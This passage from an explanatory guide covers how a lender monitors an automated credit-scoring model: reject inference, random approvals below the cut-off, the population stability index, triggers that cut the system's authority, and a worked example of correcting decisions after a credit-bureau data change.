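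Kozodoi and colleagues tested several such methods on Monedo's random sample. They measured how many applicants fell badly behind on repayments among the 20% to 40% whom each model rated safest. The rate was 23.9% for a model trained only on accepted loans, 24.0% with parceling and 31.4% when they labelled every refused applicant a defaulter. Their own method, which adds only a few carefully chosen refused applicants, lowered the rate to 22.1%. They describe the potential of reject inference as modest.

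Guessed outcomes for refused applicants were more useful for judging a model than for training one. The researchers gave these applicants random outcomes in line with their estimated risk, measured the model's accuracy on all applicants, and repeated this many times. Their estimate of how well the model ranked applicants was off by about 1 percentage point, compared with 12 when they used accepted loans alone. They estimated that better evaluation added about $29 to the profit on a $375 loan, and better training added $3. Three of the five researchers worked at Monedo at the time. The profit figures may not carry over, because Monedo's default rates were far above those of the invented lender.

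No statistical method can fully replace the missing outcomes. A method that did so would need a fact that predicts repayment but did not influence who got a loan. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) found no usable fact of this kind in either of two credit data sets. Bücker explains that a lender that selects borrowers well uses whatever predicts repayment, so any fact good enough to help has already influenced the approvals.

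Even a rough estimate requires data on the people the lender refused, and Kozodoi and colleagues acknowledge that this raises privacy questions. The invented lender already keeps those records for three years. It has to store the same fields for everyone, because otherwise the records may not be comparable. In LendingClub's files, according to *Hidden Tails*, the amount on an issued loan may be what the credit department allowed, while the amount on a rejected application is what the person asked for.

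### Approving a few applicants below the cut-off

The most reliable remedy is to lend to a few randomly chosen applicants whom the policy would refuse. *Generalization Error Bounds for Learning under Censored Feedback* (2024) divides this into two choices, how far below the cut-off to lend and what share of those applicants to approve, and suggests approving a larger share just below the cut-off, where mistakes cost less.

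Suppose 1,000 applicants a month score from 560 to 579, and the lender approves 4% of them at random for loans averaging €2,000. With a PD of 13%, the lender loses 0.13 × 57 − 0.87 × 6, or €2.19, per €100 lent, which is about €1,750 a month on the 40 loans. If it also approves 1% of the 800 applicants who score from 535 to 559, whose PD is about 25%, those eight loans cost another €1,560.

After a year, the upper band contains 480 loans. If 13% default, the 95% confidence interval runs from 10% to 16%, so the lender can be fairly sure the group's default rate is above the break-even PD of 9.5%. But about 62 people will have defaulted on loans the lender expected to lose money on. The board therefore allows these loans only in the upper band, and only for applicants who pass every affordability check. A supervisor might still object, since EU law permits a loan only if the consumer is likely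 to repay, and nobody has said whether a PD of 13% meets that test.

*Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes offering a smaller loan than the applicant requested. This limits the loss from a default, but the result is less informative because someone who repays €2,000 might have defaulted on €9,000. Some banks instead run refused applicants through a second model and lend to those who score well on it, a practice FinRegLab calls "second look". This provides outcomes for some applicants below the approval cutoff, but they don't represent the other refused applicants because the bank used the second model to choose them.

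### The population stability index

While it waits for outcomes, the lender can at least check whether its applicants still resemble the people it built the model on. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). The lender divides scores into bands and compares the share of applicants in each:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

where e is the expected share, a is the actual share and ln is the natural logarithm.

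| Score | Expected | Actual | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 560 | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
| 560 to 640 | 60% | 55% | −0.05 × ln(0.917) = 0.004 |
| Above 640 | 20% | 15% | −0.05 × ln(0.75) = 0.014 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.06 |

Each band adds zero or a positive amount to the PSI, so a rise in one band can't cancel a fall in another. By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial change. The distribution in the table therefore counts as stable, although the share of applicants in the lowest band has risen by half.

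These thresholds are conventions, which du Pisanie and colleagues trace to a textbook. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, puts the upper one at 0.2. Neither set accounts for the number of applications, n. With three bands, chance alone pushes the index above roughly 6 / n one time in twenty. That level is 0.06 for 100 applications, so chance could just about explain the result in the table, but it is 0.0006 for 10,000, which rules chance out. Using more bands raises the level, and a band that is empty in one period but not the other makes the index infinite.

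Switching to a strict statistical test creates the opposite problem, because it can flag changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable, but hardly any lender would need to act.

### What the index misses

A high PSI doesn't show that the model has become worse. *CredWise* (2026) compared loan data from 2017 and 2018 with data from earlier years. The PSI for borrowers' use of their credit limits rose from 0.10 to 0.33, but the paper cautions that this doesn't establish that the model got worse or what caused the change. Sometimes PSI can rise because only the measurement has changed. For example, if a new lender searches everybody's credit file for a marketing campaign, each person gains one more recorded search and looks riskier.

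A low population stability index (PSI) can be more dangerous than a high one. In a recession, the same kinds of people may apply with the same scores but default twice as often, and the PSI would stay low. The PSI would also have missed the lender's mismatched cut-off. The new model gave lower scores in its development data too, so the expected and actual shares of applicants in each score band would have matched.

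The lender can calculate the index for each input as well as for the score. With 200 inputs and a 1% chance of a false alarm on each, it would investigate two harmless changes a month on average. FinRegLab reports that banks may therefore give more weight to the most predictive inputs, and that some also look for unusual combinations. Some banks review how often each reason code appears, which may reveal a change in who is applying.

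### Signals and the cuts they trigger

The lender therefore watches several signals and decides in advance what each one does to the system's authority.

| Signal | Ordinary level | Trigger | Cut in authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI of the score, monthly | Below 0.02 | 0.1 | Automatic approvals fall from €10,000 to €5,000 |
| PSI of any of the ten most influential inputs, over three days | Below 0.01 | 0.05 | None by itself; with any other trigger, automatic approvals fall to €5,000 |
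| Unexplained blanks in a required input | 1% of applications | 5% in a day | Full stop |
| Referral rate | 25% | Below 20% for three days | Automatic approvals fall to €5,000 |
| Automatic refusals | 429 in three days | 490 | A person must approve refusals based on the score |
| Contested refusals that officers reverse | 20% | 35% in a month | A person must approve refusals based on the score |
| Early arrears among one month's borrowers | 90 | 120 | Wider referral band: officers decide every case with a PD above 3%, instead of 5% |
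| Complaints about the same wrong fact | None | Three in a week | A person must approve refusals based on the score |
| Decisions outside the authority limits | None | One | Full stop |

The authority withdrawn from the system depends on the harm detected. If early arrears rise, the predicted probabilities of default (PDs) are probably too low, so more borderline cases go to officers. If officers reverse many refusals, the system loses its authority to refuse applicants on the score alone. A single breach of a limit stops all automated decisions, because the gate should prevent every breach, and once it has failed, nobody can tell how many others it let through.

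The signals also help to locate a fault. If scores fall and blanks increase, the engineers check the data feeds first. If scores fall just after an advertising campaign, the lender may have attracted different people. If arrears rise while scores stay the same, the economy or the model is the more likely cause. Solozobov adds decision time to the signals available without outcomes. At the invented lender, a fall in officers' average review time from 30 minutes to 15 would cast doubt on every decision they made that week.

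FinRegLab says banks' monitoring plans describe the steps to take when data or scores change substantially. The Federal Reserve lists overlays (corrections added to a model's output), adjustment and redevelopment as responses to a model that no longer performs as expected. Redevelopment can take a year, but Ilse Brandt can lower a limit the same evening. Agreeing on triggers beforehand also means she doesn't have to argue with the sales team about whether 120 late payers is a lot.

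Triggers cause some unnecessary cuts to the system's authority. If refusals varied at random, three-day totals would pass 490 about once in 600 periods. In practice, refusals vary more than that, for example around paydays, so the lender expects a few false alarms a year.

### Changes that need fresh testing

Many faults begin with a change that somebody considered too small to test. FinRegLab reports that banks usually decide in advance which changes require new validation, such as a new use for the model or a meaningful change in its inputs. The invented lender uses this list.

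| Change | What may go wrong | Fresh tests |
|---|---|---|
| New data supplier | A field with the same name measures something else | Compare both suppliers' figures for the same applicants; four weeks of shadow running; control tests |
| Moved cut-off | Different people get refusals, and the officers' queue grows | Replay of past applications; comparison of age groups; control tests; check of the notices |
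| Use on a new product | Borrowers behave differently | Full validation on that product; new break-even PD; a new authority table |
| Same model trained again on newer loans | Scores change for some applicants | Test on later loans; replay; checks for discrimination and of the reason codes |
| Update to a software library | Scores change without anyone intending it | Rescore 10,000 stored applications; every score must match |

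Changing the cut-off score does not require revalidating the model, because its estimated probabilities of default stay the same. But if the lender raised the cut-off from 580 to 585 because funding had become more expensive, it might refuse more young applicants, and notices that quote the old minimum score would be wrong.

According to FinRegLab, many banks set conditions under which a model retrained on newer loans can skip the full validation that a new model needs. But small changes can accumulate. Ten retrainings that each change 0.5% of results could together change up to 5%, although none looked important. The invented lender therefore compares each new version with the last fully validated one, and repeats the full validation once more than 2% of results differ.

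### March 2027 at the invented lender

The list applies only to changes the lender knows about. On Monday 8 March the credit bureau, without notice, stops counting cards that a customer hasn't used for a year. One applicant owes €1,200 on a card with a €2,000 limit and has another card, with a €3,000 limit, that she hasn't used for a year. Her recorded use of her credit limits rises from 24% on Sunday to 60% on Monday, and the new figure passes every completeness test.

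By Wednesday evening the system has refused 510 people in three days, above the trigger of 490. The 170 refusals a day are below the cap of 200, so the gate hasn't intervened. The PSI for card use is 0.08, which is stable by the customary threshold but above the lender's own trigger of 0.05. Blanks and referrals look normal.

At 8:30 on Thursday, Brandt lowers the limit for automatic approvals to €5,000 and requires an officer's approval for refusals based on the score. An engineer then recalculates card use from the individual cards in 50 credit files, and 19 of the results differ from the bureau's total. At 15:10, Brandt stops the system completely because she now knows that an input is wrong, and EU law requires the lender to base its assessment on accurate information.

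On Friday the bureau confirms the change and agrees to supply the old total again from Monday.

| Date | What the lender has established | What the system may do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 11 March, 8:30 | Two triggers; cause unknown | Approve up to €5,000; refuse only under the 35% rule |
| Thursday 11 March, 15:10 | Card use is wrong | Nothing |
| Tuesday 16 March | Card use matches in 500 recalculated files; all control tests pass | Approve up to €5,000; refuse only under the 35% rule |
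| Tuesday 23 March | Five working days without a trigger | Approve up to €10,000; refuse only under the 35% rule |
| Wednesday 31 March | Card use correct in 200 refusals chosen at random | Everything in the board's table |

About 800 cases are waiting by Monday evening. Officers take those that have waited two working days, and the system rescores the rest over Tuesday and Wednesday so that a rush of approvals doesn't reach the daily cap of €1.5 million.

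Because the system's authority is reduced, officers have to read about 120 refusals and 80 larger approvals a day from 16 March. At half an hour each, these take all 18 officers Brandt can borrow from other departments, which soon want them back. She restores the system's authority over approvals first, because wrong refusals are harder to discover.

The gate also gets a new check that adds up the limits of the separate cards and holds the case if the bureau's total differs. Before anyone relies on the check, a tester deliberately enters a wrong total and confirms that the gate holds the case.

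### Putting the past decisions right

Restoring the feed doesn't help people who applied between Monday and Thursday morning. Without waiting for complaints, the lender finds them through the decision records, which contain each credit file as it arrived. It recalculates card use for all 1,450 applications and rescores them with version 5. It includes applications that went to officers, because the officers saw the wrong figure too.

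| What happened | People | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The system refused them but should have approved them | 24 | Offer the loan on the right terms |
| The system refused them but should have referred them | 60 | An officer decides |
| The system should have approved them, but it referred them and an officer refused | 30 | A different officer decides, with the right figure |
| They got a loan at too high a rate | 60 | Lower the rate from the first day and refund the difference |
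| They got a loan the system shouldn't have approved alone | 3 | The contracts stand |

Version 5 treats moderate card use as safer than almost none, so the error raised a few scores and led to the three approvals. The lender can't cancel these loans because the borrowers hid nothing.

For each refused applicant, the lender has to decide whether the refusal was wrong on 9 March, using the evidence from that day, and whether it may lend to her now, using current evidence. The first decision determines whether it owes her anything. If she has lost her job in the meantime, the lender can apologise and compensate her but can't offer the loan.

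Compensation should cover what the mistake cost the applicant. Suppose she borrowed €6,000 elsewhere for 36 months at 14.9%, when the invented lender would have charged 8.9%. Her monthly instalments are €207.70 instead of €190.50, so she pays about €620 more over the loan. Other losses are harder to value, such as a job she couldn't take because she had no car. The lender asks each applicant what happened next, since its records end with the refusal.

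Brandt told the board about the fault on Thursday. Compliance decides whether the lender must also notify a supervisor and asks the bureau to warn its other customers. Each refused applicant gets a corrected notice, because the original may have told her she was using too much of her available credit, and she may have been paying off a card ever since.

A fault that lasted as long as Commonwealth Bank's, which ran for more than four years, would be harder to put right. The invented lender deletes its records of refusals after three years, so it could not find the people it refused in the first year of such a fault. Keeping the records longer would help the lender find them, but it would mean holding financial details of tens of thousands of people who never became customers. The lender keeps to three years and checks its oldest refusals for undiscovered faults before deleting the records.
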